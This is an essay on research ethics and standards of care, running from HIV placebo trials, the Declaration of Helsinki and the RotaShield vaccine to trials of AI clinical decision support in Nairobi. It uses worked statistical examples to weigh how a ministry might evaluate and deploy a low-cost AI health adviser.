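For the placebo trial, suppose that 25 percent of babies get HIV without treatment and 15 percent with the short course. The number of women in each group is

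n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.25 × 0.75 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ (0.25 − 0.15)² ≈ 247

or about 500 in all. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the accepted risk of a false positive and the desired chance of success. The middle bracket measures how much the results will vary by luck. The last term is the square of the difference that researchers hope to detect, so a difference half as large needs about four times as many women.

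For the equivalence trial, suppose that the long and short courses both lead to transmission of 10 percent, and that researchers want to rule out an increase of 6 percentage points or more. They are worried about error in only one direction, so 1.645 replaces 1.96:

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × (2 × 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ 0.06² ≈ 309

or about 620 in all. On these assumptions, the critics were right that an equivalence trial was affordable.

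But the calculations assume different transmission rates for the short course, 15 percent in the placebo trial and 10 percent in the equivalence trial. If the true rate is 15 percent, the short course is 5 points worse than the long one, just inside the 6-point margin. With 309 women in each group, researchers could declare the two equivalent only if the observed gap was less than about 1.6 points, which has about a one in ten chance of happening. For an 80 percent chance, they would need some 27,000 women, far more than the sixteen trials were to enrol between them. Yet the same short course would prevent ten infections for every hundred women who would otherwise have had no treatment. A minister who heard only that it had failed its trial could easily reject a drug that would have saved thousands of children.

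Critics can reply that the trial would also report transmission rates of about 10 and 15 percent, which the minister could compare with the rate among untreated women. She would need to know that rate, but it varied from 25.5 percent in ACTG 076 to 18.6 percent in Bangkok. If transmission with the short course is 15 percent, the course prevents about ten infections per hundred women in the first population and fewer than four in the second.

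*Ethical issues in international collaborative research* (Lie, 2018) gives a starker example. If 30 percent of patients survive on both the established treatment and the new one, both may be effective, or 30 percent of these particular patients might have survived without either.

Researchers faced this problem in a malaria trial that compared seven days of the drug primaquine with the usual fourteen. The parasite can lie dormant in the liver and cause a relapse weeks or more than a year later, depending on the region. Cheah, Steinkamp and colleagues (2018), in *The ethics of using placebo in randomised controlled trials*, argue that without a placebo group, two courses that performed equally well might be "equally useless". The researchers could also say that rich countries had no better cure to withhold, a defence that was unavailable in 1997.

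An AI developer can make the same mistake. If the adviser gives the same answers as a famous model in 95 percent of cases, this shows only that the two are similar, and both may be no better for patients than the drug shop.

### The Helsinki rule from 2000 to 2024

The rule that Angell relied on had been in the Declaration of Helsinki since 1975. After the dispute over the HIV trials, the World Medical Association rewrote the rule. Under paragraph 29 of the 2000 version, researchers had to test a new method against the best current one, and could use a placebo only if no proven method existed. Landes reports that critics called this "out of touch with contemporary thinking".

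In 2002 the association published a note of clarification that made things worse. It allowed researchers to use a placebo even when a proven treatment existed, if they had a compelling methodological reason or if the illness was minor and the placebo added no risk of serious or irreversible harm. Since either condition was enough, a compelling methodological reason could justify a placebo even when patients might die. In *The standard of care debate*, Lie, Emanuel and colleagues (2004) remarked that even strong defenders of placebo trials had not asked for that much freedom.

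The association closed the gap in 2008 by requiring both conditions together. They now stand in paragraph 33 of the 2024 version. Researchers must test a new intervention against the best proven one unless

- no proven intervention exists; or
- they have compelling and scientifically sound reasons for needing some other comparator to find out whether the intervention works or is safe, and the participants who go without the best proven intervention face no additional risk of serious or irreversible harm as a result.

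In 2024, the World Medical Association also widened the condition about harm with a small change of wording. The 2013 version covered participants who got a placebo, nothing or a treatment "less effective than" the best proven one. The condition now covers any treatment "other than" the best proven one, so researchers can't avoid it by saying nobody knows whether their comparator is worse.

If "best proven" means the best in the world, paragraph 33 rules out the placebo groups of 1997, because HIV infection is a serious and irreversible harm. It also rules out some research that is much easier to defend. Lie gives the example of protecting babies from HIV in breast milk. Bottle-feeding prevents these infections completely, so mothers with HIV in rich countries don't breast-feed. Where the water is unsafe, breast-feeding is still better for the baby overall. Researchers testing a drug to protect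 breast-fed babies there need to know whether adding it is better than breast-feeding alone. A comparison with bottle-feeding would only measure how much worse the drug is than an option these mothers can't safely use. Lie notes that the rule would have forbidden a trial of nevirapine that led to large improvements in health.

*Setting a Minimum Standard of Care in Clinical Trials* discusses an ambiguity in the words "best proven", which could also mean the best available locally. On that reading, paragraph 33 is close to London's standard if "available" covers what sponsors could provide, and close to the local descriptive standard if it covers only what patients already get. A developer that promises to follow the Declaration should say which reading it means.

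### Four conditions for departing from the worldwide best

Wendler, Emanuel and Lie (2004), in an article also called *The standard of care debate*, looked for a way to permit useful research without giving up the worldwide best as the normal standard. They propose that ethics committees should require it by default, and make an exception only if a study meets four conditions:

1. Scientific necessity: researchers need the lower standard to answer their question.
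2. Relevance: the question matters to the host community.
3. Sufficient benefit: the host community stands to gain enough from the answer.
4. Nonmaleficence: the study makes neither the participants nor the host community worse off.

A committee could apply these conditions strictly or loosely. Lie and colleagues found very similar conditions in the guidelines of several international and national bodies, but the bodies disagreed about the details. On necessity, the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) allowed an exception only if a comparison with the best treatment could not give reliable results relevant to local health needs. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British body, let researchers consider what was practical. On benefit, CIOMS seemed to expect a definite plan to supply the treatment if it worked, while others required only that the country might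 be able to use it.

The bodies differed most on harm. The minimum requirement was that participants not lose any treatment they would otherwise have had. The Nuffield Council added treatments that the country is trying to provide nationally, even if it often fails to. The United Nations AIDS programme asked for the highest level of care attainable in the host country, which is close to the standard in London.

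These differences can change whether a trial is judged acceptable. Indonesia and Vietnam officially recommended primaquine, but doctors there were often reluctant to prescribe it because it can destroy red blood cells in patients with an inherited enzyme deficiency. Cheah and colleagues justified their placebo group by citing what doctors did in practice. Under the Nuffield rule, both countries' efforts to provide the drug count against using a placebo. The researchers did limit the harm by treating every relapse immediately and removing patients from the study after three or four relapses.

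Lie and colleagues thought it significant that so many bodies had reached the same position independently. The philosopher Udo Schüklenk denied that this was a consensus. According to Mamdani (2004), in *The Helsinki Declaration, 2000, and ethics of human research in developing countries*, Schüklenk objected that the bodies had no transparent method for choosing their members or weighing evidence, and that they had mixed economic reasons with scientific ones. Mamdani adds that Lie and colleagues deny that votes can settle a moral question but then count votes themselves. Lie and his three colleagues worked at the NIH, which had funded several of the disputed trials, though they wrote in their own names.

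The fourth condition has a more basic weakness. If "worse off" means worse off than without the study, people who normally get no treatment can't be made worse off by a placebo. The condition then amounts to the local descriptive standard. It protects the poorest people only if the committee compares the placebo with the treatment they could have had.

Some researchers have held themselves to a higher standard than these conditions require. In the 1960s, doctors treated severe cholera with fluids through a drip. About 1 percent of patients in hospital died, compared with 30 to 40 percent in villages, where hardly anyone could get a drip. Lie describes how researchers in Dhaka and Calcutta tested a drink of water, salts and sugar that people could make anywhere. They first stabilised the sickest patients with a drip and then switched some of them to the drink, although they could have compared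 the drink with what villagers had. In a trial with children, they went back to the drip if the drink failed. Patients on the drink still got less than the best treatment, but the researchers kept the drip available while they learned whether the cheap treatment worked. The drink has since saved millions of lives. A ministry could test the adviser in the same way, in a district where a nurse is on hand to take over.

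### The cervical-screening trial in Mumbai

Researchers at Tata Memorial Hospital in Mumbai began another disputed trial in 1997 or 1998 (accounts differ), mostly with NIH money. According to Chakravarthi (2025), they wanted to know whether health education and screening by trained health workers could reduce deaths from cervical and breast cancer in a poor, previously unscreened population. To screen for cervical cancer, the workers applied acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, to the cervix and looked for abnormal patches. This is cheaper and simpler than a Pap test, which needs a laboratory. The researchers offered the control group no screening and counted deaths from cervical cancer in both groups. By 2011, 98 women in the control group had died of the disease.

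Defenders of the trial, including the cancer researcher Vinay Prasad, argued that India had no universal screening programme and had a reasonable chance of adopting the vinegar method. Srinivasan and colleagues replied that the city's large public hospitals, including Tata Memorial itself, had offered free Pap tests since the early 1970s. The trial's researchers knew that some women in the control group would die because nobody had screened them.

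Mumbai's hospitals offered free tests, so "no care" was not an accurate description of what the city had. This weakens the defence more than the general argument about standards does. Defenders can still say that a free hospital test does little for women who never go to a hospital, and that the hospitals might not have coped if all the women had come. But the researchers were already in touch with these women and could have helped those who wanted a test to get one. Chakravarthi also found several differences between the English and Marathi consent forms, so the choice may not have been clearly explained to the women.

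Srinivasan and colleagues also argue that earlier studies had already confirmed the vinegar method. They cite a WHO report from 2002, when the trial had been running for several years. That report is therefore stronger evidence against continuing the trial unchanged than against starting it.

The rules lead to different conclusions about the trial. Paragraph 33 forbids the control group if a Pap test is the best proven option, because the foreseeable harm was death. Under the four conditions, the trial does well on relevance, but whether it meets the other three depends on disputed facts, above all whether the women could realistically have had a Pap test. London's standard would have required a committee to find that out before the trial began.

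### The adviser against each comparator

Suppose the ministry measures how often each source of advice makes a serious error, such as telling the mother of a dangerously ill child to wait. The rate per 1,000 consultations is 12 for current care, 8 for the local release of the adviser and 5 for the wealthy-market release. Suppose too that adding a nurse phone line would lower the local release's rate to 6, the best the districts could achieve and sustain.

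| Comparator | Serious errors per 1,000 | The local release, with 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No service | Not measurable | Unknown |
| Present local care | 12 | A third fewer errors |
| Best attainable locally | 6 | A third more errors |
| Wealthy-market release | 5 | 60 percent more errors |

The ministry can't compare the system with no service by counting bad advice, because someone who asks nobody gets none. It would have to compare illness and deaths instead.

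If the adviser is compared with present care, the ministry should release it, because it would make 160 serious errors in 20,000 consultations a day, down from 240 now. If it is compared with the version released in wealthy markets, the developer is selling poor patients a product that makes 60 more serious errors a day than the one it sells to the rich. Both statements are true, so the developer could publicize the first and a critic the second.

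The nurse line is the most useful comparator for the ministry's decision. Without it, patients suffer 40 avoidable errors a day, and five nurses might be enough to run it. A ministry that looked only at present care would miss this improvement, and one that looked only at the wealthy-market release might refuse the adviser and leave patients with the present 12 errors per 1,000. If the nurse line would take a year to set up, the choice is harder, because each day of waiting allows 80 errors that the adviser alone would have prevented.

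Lurie and Wolfe's 1997 equivalence margin was 6 percentage points on a base of 10 percent, which would have treated anything short of 60 percent more infections as close enough to equal. The local release makes exactly 60 percent more errors than the wealthy-market one, so it is on the borderline by the critics' own proportions. This suggests either that the adviser is less scandalous than it looks or that the margin was too generous. The ministry should choose its own margin before it sees the results.

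The developer measured the rate of 5 among people who could follow the advice to see a doctor that day. In a district without a doctor, the same software might do no better than the local release. This is London's point about reproducing the conditions that made a treatment work, so the ministry should test both versions in the same place.

The source of the wealthy-market release's advantage also matters. If that release is safer because clinicians check its answers, the low-resource districts can't copy it. If it is safer because it uses a larger model, or because the developer spent a month correcting its mistakes, the developer could share much of the improvement at a modest cost. Unlike a drug or a nurse, a software correction made once can serve every user. Being unable to afford the full standard is therefore a weaker excuse for a worse model than for a missing clinician.

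Finally, the error rate for present care is an average. Suppose a tenth of the people now reach a clinic that makes 3 serious errors per 1,000 consultations, and the rest rely on drug shops that make 13. The average is 12, but anyone who used the adviser instead of the clinic would be worse off. The ministry could release the adviser and still tell people near the clinic to keep going there.

### When somebody helped to create the baseline

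All these comparisons treat present care as fixed, but someone may be responsible for how bad it is. In Lie's example from a rich country, Sweden had stopped its whooping-cough vaccination programme because the old vaccine had side effects and gave poor protection. By the early 1990s only about 10 percent of Swedish infants were getting vaccinated, and there were many cases. The NIH then paid for a trial of a new vaccine there and in Italy, with a placebo group that reviewers had considered unethical in the United States. The low vaccination rate was part of the justification. But many Swedish paediatricians disagreed with the government's policy, and Lie thinks the experts who advised the government probably had an interest in joining the trial.

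If that is right, they were citing a gap in care that their own advice had helped to prolong. This would be a problem even if everyone acted in good faith. An expert who expects a better vaccine soon, and hopes to test it, has less reason to press for the existing one. As a remedy, Mark Siegler, an American medical ethicist, suggested offering every family the existing vaccine first and inviting only those who decline it to join the trial.

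IJsselmuiden argued more broadly that colonialism and debt had left Africa unable to pay for good treatment, and that foreign researchers then used the lack of treatment to justify placebo trials. This charge is weaker against an individual researcher, who didn't create the debt, than against a company that sets a drug's price and then cites that price as its reason for testing something worse.

An AI developer is in the company's position if it charges more for the supervised version of the adviser than the ministry can afford, or refuses to license it there, and then says the districts have no alternative to the cheap version. A donor is in a similar position if it ends its funding for village health workers and offers the adviser to fill the gap. So is a ministry that leaves nursing posts empty because the adviser is coming. Each can truthfully say the adviser is better than what people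 have.

That statement still matters to the patients, who have to live with present care whoever is to blame for it. Refusing the adviser to punish the developer would hurt them most. But a party that helped create the gap can't use it to excuse its own lower standard. For that party, the fair comparison is with the care people would have had if it had acted properly. If the donor's health workers made 7 serious errors per 1,000 consultations before the donor withdrew them, it should have to explain why it is now offering an adviser that makes 8. That holds even though people currently suffer 12.

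Ministries can prevent some of this by recording the care people currently receive before negotiations begin and using that record as the baseline for later reviews. Otherwise, if clinics close because people have started using the phone service, next year's review will compare the adviser with whatever local care is left, and the adviser will look better without having improved.

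## Measuring whether local people gain

A record of the care people get now is useful only if somebody then measures whether the adviser improves on it. The strongest case for letting safety standards differ between countries, that of the vaccine RotaShield, depends on such a measurement. The United States gave up the vaccine in 1999 because of a rare side effect, and children in poorer countries, who had far more to gain from it, never got it.

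### RotaShield

Rotavirus infects almost every child in the world before age five. It causes diarrhoea and vomiting, and children who lose too much fluid can die. Replacing the fluid usually saves them, so the virus kills few children where clinics are close. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Vaccine That Almost Wasn't* (2005), it killed 20 to 40 people a year in the United States and more than half a million worldwide.

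The American company Wyeth tested RotaShield mostly in the United States and Finland and found that it prevented at least 80 percent of severe cases. In its trials, five of the 10,054 vaccinated infants and one of the 4,633 infants on placebo developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. Chance could easily explain the difference, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the vaccine in August 1998 with a note about the possible risk. By May 1999, doctors had reported ten cases after vaccination. Investigators first put the risk at one in 2,500 children and later at about one in 10,000. Wyeth stopped distributing the vaccine in July 1999 and soon withdrew it. One child had died and a few dozen had needed surgery, according to the Los Angeles Times' *After Decades, Developing World Is Still Waiting for a Vital Vaccine*.

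Even for American children, the vaccine probably did more good than harm. The National Academies' *Case Study of a Mitigation-Selection Decision* works through the choice as the FDA might have faced it in 1999. Without the vaccine, rotavirus would kill about 30 children a year. With it on the market, about 15 would die, roughly ten from rotavirus and five from the bowel complication. The vaccine would also keep more than 35,000 children a year out of hospital.

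*The first rotavirus vaccine and the politics of acceptable risk* (2012), a history based on committee transcripts and interviews with former officials, helps explain the decision. Several unrelated vaccine scares were under way, and health officials worried that RotaShield would damage public confidence in all vaccines. This could be a good reason to give up a useful vaccine. If parents who heard about RotaShield then refused the measles vaccine, more children might die than RotaShield could save. But the officials were worried about American parents, and they foresaw that their decision would affect countries with very different risks.

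The table below compares a million infants in the United States with a million in a poorer country. For the United States, it uses the National Academies' middle estimates: the vaccine prevents 90 percent of rotavirus deaths, one infant in 7,000 develops the complication, and 1.3 percent of those infants die. For the poorer country, it uses much more pessimistic figures: the vaccine prevents only half the deaths, one infant in 4,670 develops the complication (the highest rate the National Academies considered), and, because surgeons are scarce, 34 percent of those infants die. *Epidemiology of intussusception in infants less than one year of age*, a study from Ghana, puts the overall death rate from the condition at 9 percent in the African region, but at 28 to 34 percent in some countries.

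| Per million infants | United States | Country where rotavirus kills 1 child in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Rotavirus deaths without the vaccine | 7.5 | 5,000 |
| Deaths the vaccine prevents | 7 | 2,500 |
| Deaths the vaccine causes | 2 | 73 |

On these figures, for each child the vaccine kills, it saves between three and four children in the United States and 34 in the poorer country. It would do more harm than good in the poorer country only if it prevented fewer than 2 percent of rotavirus deaths.

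The Canadian bioethicist Charles Weijer made a similar argument at the time. VAX's *Vaccines enter battle against an intestinal virus* reports his worst case, in which the vaccine would cause 2,000 to 3,000 deaths a year while rotavirus killed 600,000 children. He called it "imperialistic" to apply the American standard in such countries, the same charge Mbidde had made against critics of the HIV trials. Bhan and Green (2011), in *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost*, agree that withdrawing the vaccine was prudent in the United States, but think the failure to test and use it elsewhere may have led to millions of deaths.

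### Why poorer countries refused it

American officials did not stop other governments from using RotaShield, but at a WHO meeting in February 2000, some health ministers from developing countries were reluctant to use it. The Los Angeles Times reported that officials in Africa and Asia feared the political consequences of looking like a dumping ground for a vaccine that rich countries had discarded. According to Seattle Children's *2006 Pediatric Bioethics Conference*, policy makers reasoned that if the vaccine wasn't good enough for American children, it wasn't good enough for theirs. Ross, who discussed the case there, called this reasoning faulty because it ignored the difference in circumstances.

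Ross is right if that was the ministers' whole argument, but they also had a better one. Oral vaccines often work less well in poor countries, and nobody had shown how well RotaShield worked in Africa or Asia. The table suggests that even a weak vaccine would have saved lives, but it might not have been worth its price. Walker, Akramuzzaman and Lanata, in *Cost effectiveness of vaccine is being assessed*, replied to Weijer that cost-effectiveness was central to the choice. RotaShield cost $38 a dose in the United States, and each child needed three doses. At that price, vaccinating the million infants in the poorer country would have cost $114 million, or about $47,000 for each life saved. Wyeth might have charged poor countries much less, but at anything near the American price, a ministry could probably have saved more children by spending the money on something else.

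Price is another reason to doubt the figure of millions of lives. Two newer rotavirus vaccines were licensed in the United States by 2008, but Bhan and Green themselves report that no low-income country had added either to its national programme by July 2011. RotaShield would have faced many of the same obstacles. Its withdrawal probably led to a great many deaths, but far fewer than the yearly death toll multiplied by the years of delay.

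There may also have been a way to keep the vaccine and avoid most of the risk. Later American studies suggested that the complication disappeared if infants got their first dose before they were three months old. The makers of the two newer vaccines each tested theirs on more than 60,000 infants, enough to detect a risk like RotaShield's. One of them, Rotarix, caused about one extra case of intussusception per 51,000 infants in Mexico and one per 68,000 in Brazil, while preventing some 1,300 deaths in the two countries. *Maintaining Momentum for Rotavirus Immunization in Africa during the COVID-19 Era* reports that investigators have found no increase in the African countries that use Rotarix.

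RotaShield shows that a community with more to gain can reasonably accept a greater risk. The same principle applies in both places, that a vaccine should be used if it saves many more children than it harms, so this isn't a double standard. But the case doesn't support less testing. Weijer could make his argument only because Wyeth had measured the vaccine's benefits and American doctors had then measured its harms. The ministers could reasonably refuse because nobody had done the same in their countries. WHO officials learned from this and asked GlaxoSmithKline, the maker of Rotarix, to develop it for rich and poor countries in parallel.

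A developer who cites RotaShield in favour of the health adviser therefore needs to know how many people come to harm under present care and how much the adviser reduces that harm. Developers of medical AI usually know neither, because they test their systems on written cases. An AI tool in Kenya is one of the few exceptions.

### Fewer errors in Nairobi

Penda Health runs low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has less training than a doctor and often no senior colleague to ask. Penda built a tool called AI Consult on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. The tool reads the officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concern, and yellow offers advice that the officer may open or ignore. Red interrupts the officer with a serious concern, which they must acknowledge but need not act on.

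*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave the AI tool to about half of its officers. A panel of 108 physicians graded notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had used AI. Officers with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors.

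These are large effects for a tool that only comments on notes, and they come from real patients. But many errors remained. The reported figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57 to 49 percent of visits, and diagnostic errors from about 35 to 29 percent. When two graders read the same notes, they agreed on whether there was an error only somewhat more often than they would have by chance.

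A harder problem is that the graders never saw the patients and judged the care from written records. If an officer examined a child's ears but forgot to write it down, she would seem to have skipped the examination, and a tool that reminded her to record it would seem to have improved her care. Errors in history-taking fell the most, by 32 percent, as one would expect if part of the improvement was in the record. But officers with the tool also prescribed the wrong medicine less often, which better notes alone can't easily explain.

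Korom and colleagues had little evidence on whether patients recovered faster. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group and 4.3 percent in the other group said they weren't feeling better. Chance could explain the difference, and about 60 percent of the patients had no follow-up data. OpenAI paid for the study, and its staff helped analyse the results.

The tool needed a lot of help from managers. During the first month, treatment errors fell by only about 4 percent, which could have been due to chance. Penda then appointed colleagues to coach the officers and showed each officer how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. Before these changes, officers with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35 to 40 percent of visits, about as often as officers who never saw the alerts. By the end, officers with the tool did so in about 20 percent of visits.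 A ministry that buys the software without the coaching shouldn't expect the same reduction in errors.

### The randomized trial

Researchers led from the Kenya Medical Research Institute's programme with Wellcome then tested whether an almost identical tool made patients healthier. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. Research assistants phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, and six Kenyan family physicians decided which patients had suffered a treatment failure. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Neither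 the assistants nor the physicians knew which officers had used the tool.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 in the other (2.0 percent). After statistical adjustment, the odds of failure (the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment didn't) were 23 percent lower with the AI tool, an odds ratio of 0.77. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are also compatible with odds 45 percent lower or 8 percent higher, and the trial did not prove a benefit.

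It did confirm that the tool improved the notes. The physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they approved of the diagnosis or the treatment plan were about 70 percent higher in the AI group. They also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's outputs that came with red alerts and judged 92 percent safe and appropriate, 4 percent neutral, and 4.2 percent unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The fee for the model averaged $0.04 a patient.

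### Why the raw and adjusted results disagree

The adjusted result favours AI even though more patients suffered treatment failures in the AI group, with a raw odds ratio of about 1.08. The most likely explanation is that the two groups were spread very unevenly across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585.

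Suppose one clinic treats sicker patients than another, and that AI cuts treatment failures by a fifth at both. If most of the AI patients happen to attend the clinic with sicker patients, the totals can still make AI look harmful, as in this invented example:

| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 72 of 3,000 (2.4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
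| Both clinics | 60 of 4,000 (1.5%) | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) |

Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Agweyu and colleagues used a model that allows each clinic and each officer to have a different underlying failure rate, so it relies much more on comparisons between similar patients. They don't explain the reversal, and a few busy officers with unusual results may have contributed to it as well.

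The adjusted figure is the better estimate, and the researchers made it their main result, but a ministry should be wary of a benefit that appears only after adjustment. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported a "23% decrease in treatment failures", though it added that the result was not statistically significant. The 23 percent is a model's estimate of the decrease if the groups had been comparable, not an observed drop in failures. Agweyu and colleagues also found that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI, but their method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average for all of them, so the method itself produces some of the agreement between clinics.

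### Why better decisions didn't produce a proven gain in health

One reason is the trial's size. Agweyu and colleagues planned it to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2 percent to 1 percent. They would have needed about 40,000 patients for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 23 percent reduction, by the same formula as for the HIV trials and with an allowance for patients seen by the same officer. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

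Most patients in primary care also recover whatever the clinician does, as Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. If 98 of every 100 patients would be fine within two weeks anyway, a correct diagnosis can help at most two of them by this measure. The trial excluded patients who needed immediate emergency care, for whom a mistake is most likely to be fatal.

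Some benefits take longer than two weeks to appear. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. The tool suggested that she check his heart, and she heard a murmur. A specialist confirmed a heart defect and started treatment. The boy might have got over his cold within 14 days with or without the tool, and the trial would then have counted him as a success either way.

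For all these reasons, the tool may have helped patients in ways the trial couldn't detect. Other findings suggest that it changed the notes more than the care. Officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, which would improve the written treatment plan even if the patient received the same drugs. The trial found no clear difference in whether officers prescribed antibiotics correctly, started treatment for high blood pressure or referred malnourished children. Officers fully followed the advice in only about a fifth of the red-alert cases that physicians reviewed, and the physicians thought the officer's response was unjustified in 72 percent of them. The trial also included nothing like the coaching that had reduced errors in 2025.

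An improvement was also hard to show at Penda because it already audited its officers and gave them regular feedback. Agweyu and colleagues think the tool might help more in weaker clinics. That is plausible, but a weaker clinic may lack the laboratory test or medicine that the tool recommends.

The tool's low price makes even a modest benefit worthwhile. The best estimate is that it prevents five treatment failures per 1,000 patients for $40 in model fees, or $8 per failure. Spending on antibiotics also fell by $0.15 a patient, more than the model cost, though neither figure includes the staff and software needed to run it. A health service that already has officers and electronic records could reasonably use such a tool before anyone proves that it improves health, as long as it keeps checking for harm. The AI group had 14 deaths or hospital admissions and the other group had 17, which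 is reassuring, but there were far too few cases to rule out a rare danger.

The same reasoning doesn't extend to the ministry's adviser. At Penda, a trained officer could reject unsafe outputs before they reached the patient, whereas the adviser's users would receive them directly. Those users might also gain much more than Penda's patients did, because they now rely on a drug seller. The ministry can't determine either the risk or the benefit from the trial, so it will need its own evidence.

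### Tuberculosis X-rays and a maths tutor

Benefits are easier to measure when the system does a narrow task with a clear right answer, such as checking chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. The disease kills more than a million people a year, but many districts have nobody trained to read the X-rays. Software can score them instead, and people with high scores then have a laboratory test. Since 2021, WHO has recommended that health services may use such software in place of a human reader when screening people aged 15 and over. The recommendation is not limited to poor countries, so it meets the test of resting on a principle that doesn't mention a place.

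WHO's minimum target for this kind of test is to flag 90 percent of people who have tuberculosis and clear 70 percent of those who don't. In a 2021 *Lancet Digital Health* study, Zhi Zhen Qin and colleagues compared five commercial programs that read X-rays, using nearly 24,000 people in Bangladesh. All five did better than the radiologists, but only two met the target. The programs did worse with older people and those who had had tuberculosis before.

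Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, of whom 20 have tuberculosis. A program that just meets the target flags 18 of them, along with 294 healthy people. The clinic then runs 312 laboratory tests instead of 1,000 and misses two patients. The laboratory tests correct nearly all of the false alarms and give anyone a way to judge the software's accuracy. The health adviser's answers get no such check, because nobody routinely finds out whether the child with a fever had malaria. But even in tuberculosis, finding a patient only helps if the clinic has drugs to treat her.

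Education has another advantage, since exams can measure fairly directly what a tutor is meant to improve. In June 2026, Google DeepMind reported in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* that eight weeks of teacher-led work with its Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations in a randomized trial. That gain would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile, and it is more than students there typically learn in a year. The company was testing its own product, but this is still much better evidence of local benefit than a high benchmark score.

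The strongest students gained most, so local people can gain on average while those with the greatest need gain least. This doesn't harm weaker students unless they compete with stronger ones for the same few places in secondary school. The ministry could face the same problem with the health adviser. A mother who reads well and can describe symptoms precisely may get good advice, while one who shares a phone and speaks a less common dialect gets little. The ministry should therefore measure the gains separately for the people it most wants to help.

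### The argument that delay also kills

Testing takes time, and people fall ill in the meantime. Defenders of the HIV trials made this argument, and Weijer made it about rotavirus. If the AI adviser is better than the drug shop, every month of testing leaves sick people with worse advice than they could have had. Regulators also tend to notice deaths from bad advice more than deaths from delay. A journalist can more easily find a child who died after following the AI adviser's bad advice than one who would have lived if it had arrived a year earlier. An official who fears blame will therefore be too cautious.

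The critics reply that anyone can claim urgency, and that those who do often have something to sell. The districts lacked doctors for years before the developer arrived, and the developer could have used part of that time to test the adviser. Urgency is also an argument for any untested treatment, good or bad, since each would save lives if it worked. And once a tool is in use everywhere, it is hard to tell whether it helps, because there are no non-users left for comparison.

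Bhan and Green regret the loss of RotaShield, but they would not accept urgency alone as a justification either. On the principles they apply, a public health programme may expose people to some harm only if there is evidence that it works in real conditions and if there is no less harmful way to achieve the same end. RotaShield at least had evidence from trials. A developer with only a benchmark score has shown that the need is urgent, but not that the adviser meets it.

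Whether local people gain depends on how often the adviser makes serious errors. Suppose again that it answers 20,000 questions a day and that present care results in 12 serious errors per 1,000 consultations. The developer expects the adviser to make 8 per 1,000, which would prevent 80 errors a day, or 29,200 a year. The ministry fears that it might make 20 per 1,000, because nobody has tested it locally. That would add 160 errors a day, or 58,400 a year.

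Let *p* be the probability that the developer is right, *B* the errors prevented in that case and *H* the errors added otherwise. Releasing the adviser now is better than waiting a year if

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*, or *p* > *H* ÷ (*B* + *H*)

With these numbers, *p* must be more than 58,400 ÷ 87,600, or two thirds. A ministry that thought the developer had a 50% chance of being right should wait, even though waiting might lead to 29,200 more errors.

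But the ministry has more than two options. It could release the adviser everywhere and withdraw it after three months if the results are bad. It could also release it in a randomly chosen half of the districts, compare results with the other districts for three months, and then extend or stop it.

| Choice, over one year | If the adviser makes 8 errors per 1,000 | If it makes 20 | Better than waiting if *p* is above |
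|---|---|---|---|
| Wait a year | No change | No change | – |
| Release everywhere for the year | 29,200 fewer | 58,400 more | 67% |
| Release everywhere, stop after 3 months if harmful | 29,200 fewer | 14,600 more | 33% |
| Release in half the districts, decide after 3 months | 25,550 fewer | 7,300 more | 22% |

Testing in half of the districts keeps seven eighths of the possible benefit and risks only an eighth of the harm of a full year's release. It is the best of the four choices if the ministry's confidence is between 22 and 67 percent. Above 67 percent, releasing everywhere does better, but only if the ministry would notice the harm just as quickly without any districts to compare. That is unlikely, because illness also rises and falls with the seasons. The strongest form of the delay argument therefore supports starting a trial soon, and the developer can't use it to justify skipping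 the trial.

Three months is a realistic time for such a test. Agweyu and colleagues enrolled all their patients in 12 weeks, although the results took about another year to appear. To distinguish 8 errors per 1,000 from 12, the ministry would have to grade about 9,700 consultations in each group, or somewhat more if errors cluster in particular villages. Five clinicians spending five minutes on each consultation could grade both groups in about 40 working days. Recording what drug sellers and neighbours tell people in the other districts would be harder. The ministry could perhaps send trained visitors to describe a sick child and note the advice they receive.

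The calculation leaves out several things that could change the answer. It treats an error the adviser causes as no worse than one it prevents, but many people think causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. If the ministry counts each added error as twice as bad, it should release the adviser for the full year only if it is at least 80 percent confident. A scandal could also make people distrust vaccination or the clinic, as American officials feared in 1999. And as the trial at Penda showed, a reduction in errors may produce a much smaller improvement in health, so the benefits of speed may be smaller than one would expect from the figure of 29,200 errors.

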